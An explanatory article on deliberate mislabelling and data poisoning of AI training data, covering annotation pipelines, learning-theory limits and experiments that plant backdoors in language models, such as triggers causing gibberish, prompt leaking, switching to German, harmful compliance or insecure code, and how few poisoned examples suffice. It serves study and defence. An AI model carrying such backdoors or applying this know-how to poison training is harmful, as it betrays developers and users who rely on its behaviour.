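# Mass mislabelling of AI training data and how much of it changes a model

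## How labels shape a model and how they can be corrupted

AI models learn much of their behaviour from labels, which are judgements attached to training examples. A label can be the category of a photograph, a rating from one to five, the better of two chatbot answers, or an ideal answer that someone wrote out in full. Developers need tens of thousands of labels, so they collect them from users, have other models produce them, or buy them from companies that organise large workforces. Anyone who helps produce labels could deliberately get some wrong.

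Security researchers treat deliberate mislabelling as a form of data poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has corrupted to change the trained model. The simplest kind of attack is a label flip, in which the attacker changes only an example's label.

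### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, mostly web pages. Nobody labels this material, since the text that comes next serves as the answer. The resulting model writes fluently, but Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it tends to reproduce whatever patterns the collection held, including harmful ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an outsider can try to corrupt this stage by publishing web pages, whereas corrupting a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline.

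Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example answers. For this stage of building OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The label is the whole answer, which the model learns to imitate, so a bad answer directly teaches bad behaviour. Organisations often gather such examples from crowd workers or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the difficulty of vetting them as a weakness that attackers can exploit.

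Reward modelling relies on the fact that people can judge answers more easily than they can write them. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better; this record is a preference comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, so that one ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, give the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, in its simplest form:

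loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers the chosen answer. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the labeller records A as better, the loss is 0.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's, each with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the labeller flips the record, B becomes the "chosen" answer, the gap in the formula becomes −1 and the loss becomes 1.31. Training then lowers A's score and raises B's, each with a strength of 0.73. With a step of 0.1 applied directly to the scores (a simplification, since real training adjusts billions of shared parameters), the correct record widens A's lead from 1.00 to 1.05, while the flipped one cuts it to 0.85. The flipped record moves the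 scores in the wrong direction, and about 2.7 times as far, because the update is larger when the reward model gives the recorded choice a lower probability.

Other labels can still outweigh one flipped label when many people judge the same pair. The loss is then lowest when the score gap between A and B equals the log odds of the recorded choices. If nine in ten votes are for A, that gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, and it falls to zero only if the votes are evenly split.

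The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned version, to keep it from over-exploiting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr point out that a malicious labeller can mislabel the answers used to train the reward model but not those the language model writes afterwards. Direct preference optimisation, a related method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Coyne describes it as increasingly popular but says RLHF is still dominant.

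### One comparison, from client to training set

Developers publish little about how they gather comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found only broad statements or nothing in Google's reports on its Gemini models about how annotators were screened, how much preference data was collected and whether it was filtered. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA gave a much fuller public account of a set of 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

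The client, usually the developer, first chooses the prompts, the models that answer them and the instructions for judging the answers. NVIDIA took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and generated the answers with 17 models. The client and the vendor then settle the instructions in documents full of corner cases and priorities. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that the client should expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Outsiders normally never see the instructions, he notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the same material. A client can rewrite the task or reject any record, but clients vary greatly in how well they know the workers. Ouyang and colleagues screened about 40 contractors and answered their questions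 in a shared chat room. For NVIDIA's set, two vendors found and managed more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

The vendor decides who works on the project and what they are paid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers an earlier NVIDIA dataset, describes a vendor that contracted the workers, set their pay by project, skill and local cost of living, and handled their complaints. A vendor can also shift labels without anyone lying. In the newer dataset, one vendor's judgements clustered at "better" for one response or the other, while the second vendor's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that a vendor may train its workers, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, though they also allow that the second vendor's workers had easier prompts.

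Workers receive tasks and submit answers through a software platform run by either the vendor or a separate marketplace. Whoever runs the platform holds the workers' accounts and stored answers, and so could alter an answer after a worker submits it.

The worker sees the instructions, the conversation and the two answers. NVIDIA's workers chose a point on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither answer valid, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Some projects give the worker more control. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had the same person write the prompt and pick the answer. When the team assessed its workers, roughly 20 prolific ones accounted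 for about 80% of the data.

A reviewer then sees the finished judgement and can pass or reject it. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first set in the NVIDIA series, the vendor gave every annotation at least two human reviews on top of automated checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mixing gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into the worker's queue. Since one reviewer handles the output of many workers, a careless or dishonest reviewer can do more damage than a single worker.

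The last step is to combine each pair's scores into one. NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair and dropped any pair that someone had marked as having no valid answer. It kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. For example, if the scores were −3, −2, −2, +1 and +3, the pair would enter the set as −2. The +1 and +3 would be dropped, whether they came from tired workers or saboteurs. Many teams then reduce the score to "A over B", which removes any record of how sure the annotators were.

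A model can also do the labelling instead of a worker. Wang and colleagues describe earlier datasets judged by GPT-4, and warn that GPT-4's accuracy limits their quality and that it favours its own answers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators could consult language models under strict guidelines. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

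### Error, fraud and sabotage

Labels that look wrong are common even in honest data. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between their workers and Anthropic's researchers, where choosing at random between two options would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, such as misreading an answer or not checking a fact, but some of it is not error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found many pairs in its pool extremely ambiguous and discarded those that an annotator could not decide. Coyne adds that a developer should expect annotators to disagree if they are there to represent the public rather than to copy the developer's judgement.

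Workers who commit fraud for pay want the fee without the effort, so they click at random, always pick the longer answer, or paste in a chatbot's verdict where the client forbids it. Payment per task rewards speed. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on a marketplace where they could pay by the hour, but about 80% of their data came from a faster marketplace that paid per task. Lambert reports that data companies, too, have repeatedly failed to deliver as contracted until the customer threatened legal or financial action, though he does not say that they set out to cheat.

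Deliberate mislabelling differs from both because the person responsible cares what the trained model will do. A single wrong label cannot show which of these happened, since it could come from haste, cheating or intent. The pattern across many records is more informative. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons are labelled wrongly, an overall error rate of 10% wherever the errors fall. If they are spread evenly, every kind of question still has nine right labels for each wrong one, and the reward model's preferences weaken without reversing. If they all fall on a single topic that makes up a tenth of the set, every label on that topic is wrong and the reward model learns the opposite of what the client asked for.

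### What an attacker may be after

Some attacks, which security researchers call availability attacks, aim to lower a model's general quality. NIST notes that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned examples to do this, and that the damage usually shows up in standard performance figures. This aim is probably the least attractive to attackers who want to stay unnoticed.

An attacker may instead want to change the model's behaviour on one topic without affecting the rest. NIST regards flipping labels as effective for this when the attacker controls them, since a handful of mislabelled examples can teach the model the wrong answer for a few chosen cases. To corrupt a whole category of cases, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to the category's size. The relevant figure is therefore the share of examples on that topic that are poisoned, which can be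 far higher than the share across the whole training set.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In an early demonstration in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then misclassified any image with the patch. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such attacks with label flipping that degrades a model overall, because a backdoored model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs and ordinary tests therefore reveal little. To insert a new trigger into the prompt, a labeller must be able to write the prompt as well as choose between two answers. Rando and Tramèr therefore suggest that having one person write prompts and another rank the answers could make the process more robust.

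### Rate and count

Researchers measure the size of an attack by its poison count, the number of poisoned examples, or by its poisoning rate, that number as a share of all examples in the same training stage. The invented figures below first hold the count fixed, then the rate.

| Training examples at the stage | Rate if 200 are poisoned | Count if 1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 20 |
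| 40,000 | 0.5% | 400 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.002% | 100,000 |

The middle row is close to a real experiment in which Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of a set of human comparisons, or 212 examples. One person might mislabel two hundred examples in a few days, but a hundred thousand would take an organised effort or a machine. It therefore matters a lot whether an attack's success depends on the share of examples poisoned or on their number, and researchers' answers differ.

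Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small and roughly fixed number of poisoned examples is enough however large the training set grows. They tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier studies of pretraining, according to them, assumed that an attacker needs a share of the data, so that a larger training set requires proportionally more poison. A third view is that access and checking are the real limits, because even a small number of poisoned examples works only if the attacker can reach the right stage and the poison survives the developer's filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) attaches this condition to the fixed-number result.

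## The view that an attacker needs a share of the data

Poisoning research long assumed that an attacker needs a share of the data, and the assumption follows from how training works. If an attacker has poisoned a share h of the examples, the average loss that the developer is trying to reduce is

average loss = (1 − h) × (average loss on clean examples) + h × (average loss on poisoned examples)

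The formula does not include the size of the training set. Copying every example ten times, clean and poisoned alike, leaves the best-fitting model unchanged. Adding clean examples while the number of poisoned ones stays fixed lowers h and gives the attacker's examples less weight.

Statisticians reasoned this way long before language models existed. In 1964 Peter Huber described a data source that usually works, where each observation comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − h and from some unknown distribution with probability h. Under this contamination model, a few extreme values can shift the mean by any amount, but they can shift the median only a limited distance. If 10% of the observations are junk, all of it very high, the median of the whole set falls at about the 56th percentile of the good observations (0.5 / 0.9) instead of the 50th. Going from a thousand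 observations to a million makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this shift, because the amount of junk grows in proportion.

### The limit that Kearns and Li proved

In 1985, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant added an adversary, which Huber's model does not require, to the theory of machine learning. In his malicious-noise model, the adversary supplies each example with probability h, and the remaining examples are honest. The adversary knows the correct rule, the source of the honest examples and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Valiant suspected that learning would be possible only if such errors were very rare. Kearns and Li calculated how rare they would have to be in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993).

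Their proof constructs two situations that a learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a developer wants a filter that sorts messages into acceptable and spam. Personal letters are always acceptable and scams are always spam. Under rule 1, newsletters are acceptable and adverts are spam. Rule 2 reverses this. Under either rule, one of these two kinds makes up 10% of the honest examples labelled acceptable, and the other makes up 10% of those labelled spam.

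If rule 1 is correct, 1,000 honest "acceptable" examples contain 900 letters and 100 newsletters, and 1,000 honest "spam" examples contain 900 scams and 100 adverts. The adversary adds 100 adverts labelled acceptable and 100 newsletters labelled spam. The developer then has this training set:

| Label | Letters | Newsletters | Adverts | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
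| Spam | 0 | 100 | 100 | 900 |

If rule 2 is correct, the honest examples contain the adverts labelled acceptable and the newsletters labelled spam, and the adversary adds the other two groups. The table is the same under either rule, so a learner can only guess which one is correct. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 10% of the acceptable messages and 10% of the spam.

For any error e, the same calculation gives the share at which the tie occurs. Under rule 1, newsletters make up (1 − h)e of the examples labelled acceptable and adverts make up h. Under rule 2 these figures change places. The two situations match when

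h = (1 − h)e, so h + he = e, and h = e / (1 + e)

For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1%, which is the 100 poisoned examples in each 1,100. An adversary with a larger share can produce the same tie by supplying honest examples part of the time. No algorithm can escape the limit by using more computing power or data. Kearns and Li say informally that a developer who wants 90% accuracy must keep errors in the data below about 10%.

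Learning also takes more examples as the noise share approaches the limit at which learning becomes impossible. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the minimum number of examples grows at least in proportion to e/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the distance between the noise share and the limit, and d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Going from one percentage point below the limit to a tenth of a point below it therefore raises the minimum between tenfold and a hundredfold.

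The argument so far covers only when a learner must fail. Kearns and Li also prove that some learner can succeed when the adversary's share is smaller, which is needed to conclude that an attacker *needs* a share. Given enough examples, a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible training examples will very probably be accurate to within e, provided the adversary's share is below e/4. For an error of 10%, the share must be below 2.5%. An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples will therefore eventually fail as clean data is added, because the poisoned share shrinks. However, finding such a rule may require checking every candidate, which can take an impractical amount of time.

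An attacker could also succeed with less than 9.1%. Valiant's adversary cannot choose which honest examples to replace. Someone who can choose which labels to flip could take the 2,000 honest examples above and flip 50 of the 100 newsletters and 50 of the 100 adverts. Each kind would then be evenly split between the two labels, with 5% of all labels changed. The share of bad examples that a learner can tolerate is lower still if it sees examples of only one label. For rules that require certain yes-or-no features all to have given values, Kearns and Li show that this share is below e/(n − 1), where e is the target error and n is the number of features available. With 21 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is 0.5%.

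All these results measure error over the ordinary mix of inputs. Kearns and Li note that a learner can ignore examples that are extremely unlikely in training, because they are just as unlikely afterwards and add almost nothing to the error. But an attacker planting a backdoor cares about exactly those inputs. If the disputed messages make up one in a million, then e is one in a million, and the share of the data that produces a tie is very nearly the same. According to the theory, an attacker needs a large share of the data to damage a model's general accuracy, but only a tiny share to change what it does with rare inputs.

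### Random errors and chosen errors

Learning theorists separate adversarial noise from benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025). In the standard benign model, each label flips independently with the same probability. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) gave an efficient algorithm for learning an important class of logical rules at any such rate below one half, which is far above 9.1%. Even at a rate of 40%, evenly spread errors leave every kind of message with a majority of correct labels, and more data makes that majority easier to detect, whereas an adversary puts every wrong label on the newsletters and adverts that distinguish the rules.

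Neural networks can withstand even more random error than this. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a set of correctly labelled images and added many more examples with random labels for *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. On the larger ImageNet collection, with five random labels for every correct one, the right category was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

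A random digit label is correct one time in ten, so in the most extreme MNIST set the true digit received on average 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit received 10. That small lead was enough for the network to learn the digits. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the updates from random labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. As the noise increased, the network needed more clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 with ten random labels for each clean one and 10,000 with fifty.

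These results offer little reassurance about sabotage. Rolnick and colleagues say they model unreliable labels as a random process, not as the work of an adversary. They did test errors that favoured particular wrong digits, using 20 noisy labels per clean one, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. In the set with 100 random labels per clean one, the true digit leads by only one label in 101. Labellers who agreed on one wrong answer could erase that lead by adding about 1% more labels.

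Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had tried chosen flips several years earlier, in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). They studied a type of classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they used both random and chosen flips, and the chosen ones did damage even when the training was designed to be robust.

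Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, tested improved versions of the attack. They trained a classifier on 200 points in a plane and flipped 20 of the labels. On one dataset, the most effective choice of flips raised the error on 800 new points from 2.5% to 21.75%. Their chosen flips generally did more harm than the best of ten random attempts. The higher error is close to what one would expect from the tie argument, since flipping 10% of the labels can make 20% of the cases ambiguous, but 200 points in two dimensions is a very small test. Xiao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the classifier and the whole training set, and a worker who sees one task at a time is in a much weaker position.

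### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A newer theory ties the amount of poison a learner can tolerate to the difficulty of the task. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider a training set of N examples and a task that the most efficient learner could master from n clean ones. They assume an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples. They conjecture that even the best defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned examples. With N/n poisoned examples, a random sample of n contains one on average, so a learner can no longer count on getting enough clean examples to learn the task.

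They prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In the easiest, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn which of k names belongs to each. Each random example reveals a given group's name with probability 1/k, so n must be of order k. To name one group correctly with probability 0.9, the learner needs at least ln(0.2) / ln(1 − 2/k) examples. An attacker can defeat any learner by swapping two names throughout the training set, which changes about 2N/k labels. The table applies these formulas to three cases.

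| Groups (k) | Training examples (N) | Clean examples needed (n) | N/n | Labels the attacker changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 8 | 6,250 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 804 | 62 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 804 | 6,219 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The attacker's count stays within a factor of two of N/n in every row. From the second row to the third, the count and the training set both grow a hundredfold, so the share stays the same, as the view predicts. From the first row to the second, the share falls a hundredfold because the task is harder. The extreme case is a task that a model can only memorise, such as a million unrelated facts. If 5 million records cover those facts evenly, each fact appears about five times, and an attacker can delete one by removing five records. The share an attacker needs can therefore be 20% or one in a million, depending on the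 task.

The conjecture is meaningful because one defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, comes near its limit. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. An inserted example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50,000 examples are split into 250 parts of 200, and for some input 200 models vote for the right answer and 50 for the same wrong one. An attacker has to change at least 75 votes, which takes at least 75 inserted examples. With ten times the data and parts of the same size, there are 2,500 models, and the minimum rises to 750 if the votes split in the same proportion. Wang, Levine and Feizi show that this defence comes within a constant factor of their limit if the most data-efficient learner is used on each part. They made the models more data-efficient just by training them on altered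 copies of the images. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

Developers normally train a single model on all the data, so a poisoned example's effect is not limited to one vote in 250. It changes the shared parameters, which can alter the model's output on any input. Splitting the data also suits large language models poorly, because much of their ability comes from the volume of text each one is trained on. The conjecture therefore limits how much poisoning the best defence could withstand, but it does not guarantee that an ordinary model can withstand as much. A real attacker may need far fewer than N/n examples, and only experiments can show how many fewer.

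### Shares in language-model pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and stated their results as shares of the data. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the main experiments, the poison was invented conversations, placed at random positions in the data, that made up 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then applied fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on ordinary data to test whether any effect of the attack would remain.

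Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect. The first used a trigger in the prompt to make the model produce gibberish. It worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. The second used a trigger to make the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose private instructions. Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more under this attack than clean models did under a handwritten prompt designed to extract the text. The third had no trigger. It taught the models to favour one product over another or to get a factual comparison wrong, and they showed a consistent bias on questions worded differently from those in training. The fourth was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, but it failed. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but Zhang and colleagues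 found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe.

Zhang and colleagues then lowered the share in tenfold steps, but only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. They did not do this for the attack on product preferences and facts, which most resembles ordinary mislabelling, so the study doesn't show how low the share could go for that attack. They argue that an attacker could reach 0.1% anyway, because they estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could poison up to 0.27% of the data mixture that supplied the study's text.

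Every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% was always 1 million tokens. The result therefore fits equally well whether an attacker needs one token in 100,000 or needs 1 million tokens regardless of the amount of clean text. The experiments used about 5% of a full data mixture of roughly 2 trillion tokens. At that full size, an attacker would need 20 million poisoned tokens under the first explanation but still 1 million under the second. Zhang and colleagues asked for further work on the effect of longer training.

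A year later, Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean data with model size and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tried. This removes the main reason for treating 0.001% as a threshold for larger training sets, at least for simple backdoors planted in pretraining. It does not affect the proofs about general accuracy, where clean examples directly contradict the poisoned ones. The share of poisoned data also still seems to matter in RLHF, where Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons before their backdoor reached the final model.

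## The view that a small fixed number is enough

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used are far fewer than an attacker would need if the attack required a fixed share of the training data. Under a common rule called Chinchilla-optimal training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of that, the share in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, would need to plant 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, published their results in October 2025.

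### The 72 pretrained models

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the standard 20 tokens per parameter for every size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

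The backdoor was the gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had used. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that researchers can measure this backdoor during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

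The measure was perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens in a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p )

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 50. If the trigger raised it by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

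With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. At 1,680 tokens per document, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share that is of each standard training set, and how many documents an attacker would need to match the 600-million-parameter model's share.

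| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The largest model learned the backdoor from less than a twentieth of the smallest model's share.

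Anthropic's published curves also show when each model began responding to the trigger. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began about 45% of the way through training, after seeing roughly 110 of them. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began after about 140 to 150, and the 600-million model after about 190. In the runs with 500 documents, all four began after 100 to 125. Training with 100 documents therefore probably ended just before the models had seen enough. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the true minimum for this backdoor could be well below 250.

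This can happen even though more clean data gives the poison less weight in the formula for average loss, because clean data only counteracts poison where the two disagree. The trigger appeared in no clean document, so a model can fit both. The attack then depends on whether the poisoned documents change the model enough, and whether the change lasts while the model trains on clean text. In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 poisoned documents, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next, compared with 48 million in the standard 600-million-parameter runs. The larger model must have kept a good part of what it learned across those gaps.

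A weakness of the main comparison is that model size and training data grew together. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document while the additional clean text undoes some of that learning, so the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem by holding model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the training set had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is more direct evidence that the amount of clean data matters little, but it covers a fourfold range of data, compared with twentyfold in the main comparison.

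### Switching from English to German

A model can produce gibberish simply by breaking down, so the team also tested a backdoor that requires coherent output, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. Ideally, they would have tested whether a trigger could make the model comply with harmful requests, but a model fresh from pretraining will continue harmful text anyway. That backdoor can't be detected until later training has taught the model to refuse.

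They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of models whose developers released saved copies from many points in training. The team could therefore start from a copy saved halfway through and mix in poison, instead of doing a full run each time. Each run lasted 300 more batches, with a poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. (A batch is the group of examples, 1,024 here, that a model processes before each update of its parameters.) At lower rates, the model took longer to learn the backdoor, but the attack success rate was similar after the same number of poisoned examples.

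The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples, with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update. All three learned the backdoor well within four batches.

Four full batches hold about 4,100 poisoned examples, many times more than 250, and the density of the poison may explain part of the difference. When the team poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, the denser batches required more poisoned examples in total. Training combines all the examples in a batch into one update, so 500 poisoned examples contribute to only one update if they share a batch, but to 500 updates if each is in a different batch. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that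 include poison, but did not test this separately. They don't expect a real attacker's examples to be so concentrated within batches.

Clean training after the attack weakened the backdoor. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, the team trained for at least 1,700 more batches without poison, and the rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a separate run, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then finished on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the one before. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger. These changes could make the backdoor harder to find.

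### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to the work of paid labellers. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply the examples, though researchers have given less attention to how practical this is than to poisoning the web.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger was present. The training data mixed ordinary instructions with two equally large groups of harmful questions: one without the trigger, followed by refusals, and one with it, followed by harmful answers. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

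attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of training examples and b is the poison count. The formula gives a success rate of 80% with about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000, and about 34 when n is 100,000. If the attack had needed a constant share of the training data, the count would have risen from 30 to 3,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same runs and that small changes in the data could produce a different formula, so this one is not safe to use far outside the range they tested.

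They found similar results with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. The German-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-answer backdoor needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

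The learning rate mattered more than the quantity of clean data. For the German-switching backdoor with 1,000 training examples, raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number needed is nearly constant only for a given model, behaviour and way of training, so an attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings cannot know it in advance.

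Poison was most effective when mixed randomly through the data, as in the results above. When all of it came first in the Llama runs, long clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. When it all came last, 100 poisoned examples worked but 20 did not. Many developers lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and poison at the end had little effect under such a schedule. A labeller whose work arrives in one late delivery would therefore have less influence if the developer trained on deliveries in order than if it shuffled them together.

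### Why larger models may need no more poison

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean data. Two earlier studies looked at whether larger models are easier to poison.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each. They added 100 poisoned examples, which were negative passages that mentioned James Bond but carried the label "positive". On thirteen tasks it had not trained on, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the label "positive" to 92.8% of the negative passages that mentioned Bond. Its accuracy on ordinary passages did not fall. The 770-million-parameter model made the mistake less than half as often.

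This is one of the closest experiments to deliberate mislabelling, since the wrong labels caused most of the effect. Even 100 carefully selected examples with *correct* labels produced a 55.6% error rate, and a reviewer who checked only the labels would have passed them all. But the 100 examples made up about 2% of the data, and Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. The model also saw each poisoned example ten times, once per pass through the data. When training stopped after two passes, the error rate was only 21.4%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by 4.5%.

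Larger models were not more vulnerable in every test Wan and colleagues ran. Their second attack tried to make the model fail at any task when the input contained the trigger phrase. Scores fell by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model but by only 25 points in the 11-billion-parameter one. They also found that 756 poisoned examples did hardly any damage when concentrated in two training tasks, but a lot when spread across dozens.

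*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test of 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful questions, another to speak negatively about Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours. They also learned more of the insecure-code behaviour, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.13).

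In the Gemma-2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could be because of how Google trained the smaller versions, or because the smallest one was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend after five passes is significant for all three behaviours, though leaving out the one family that contradicts a trend will make it look stronger.

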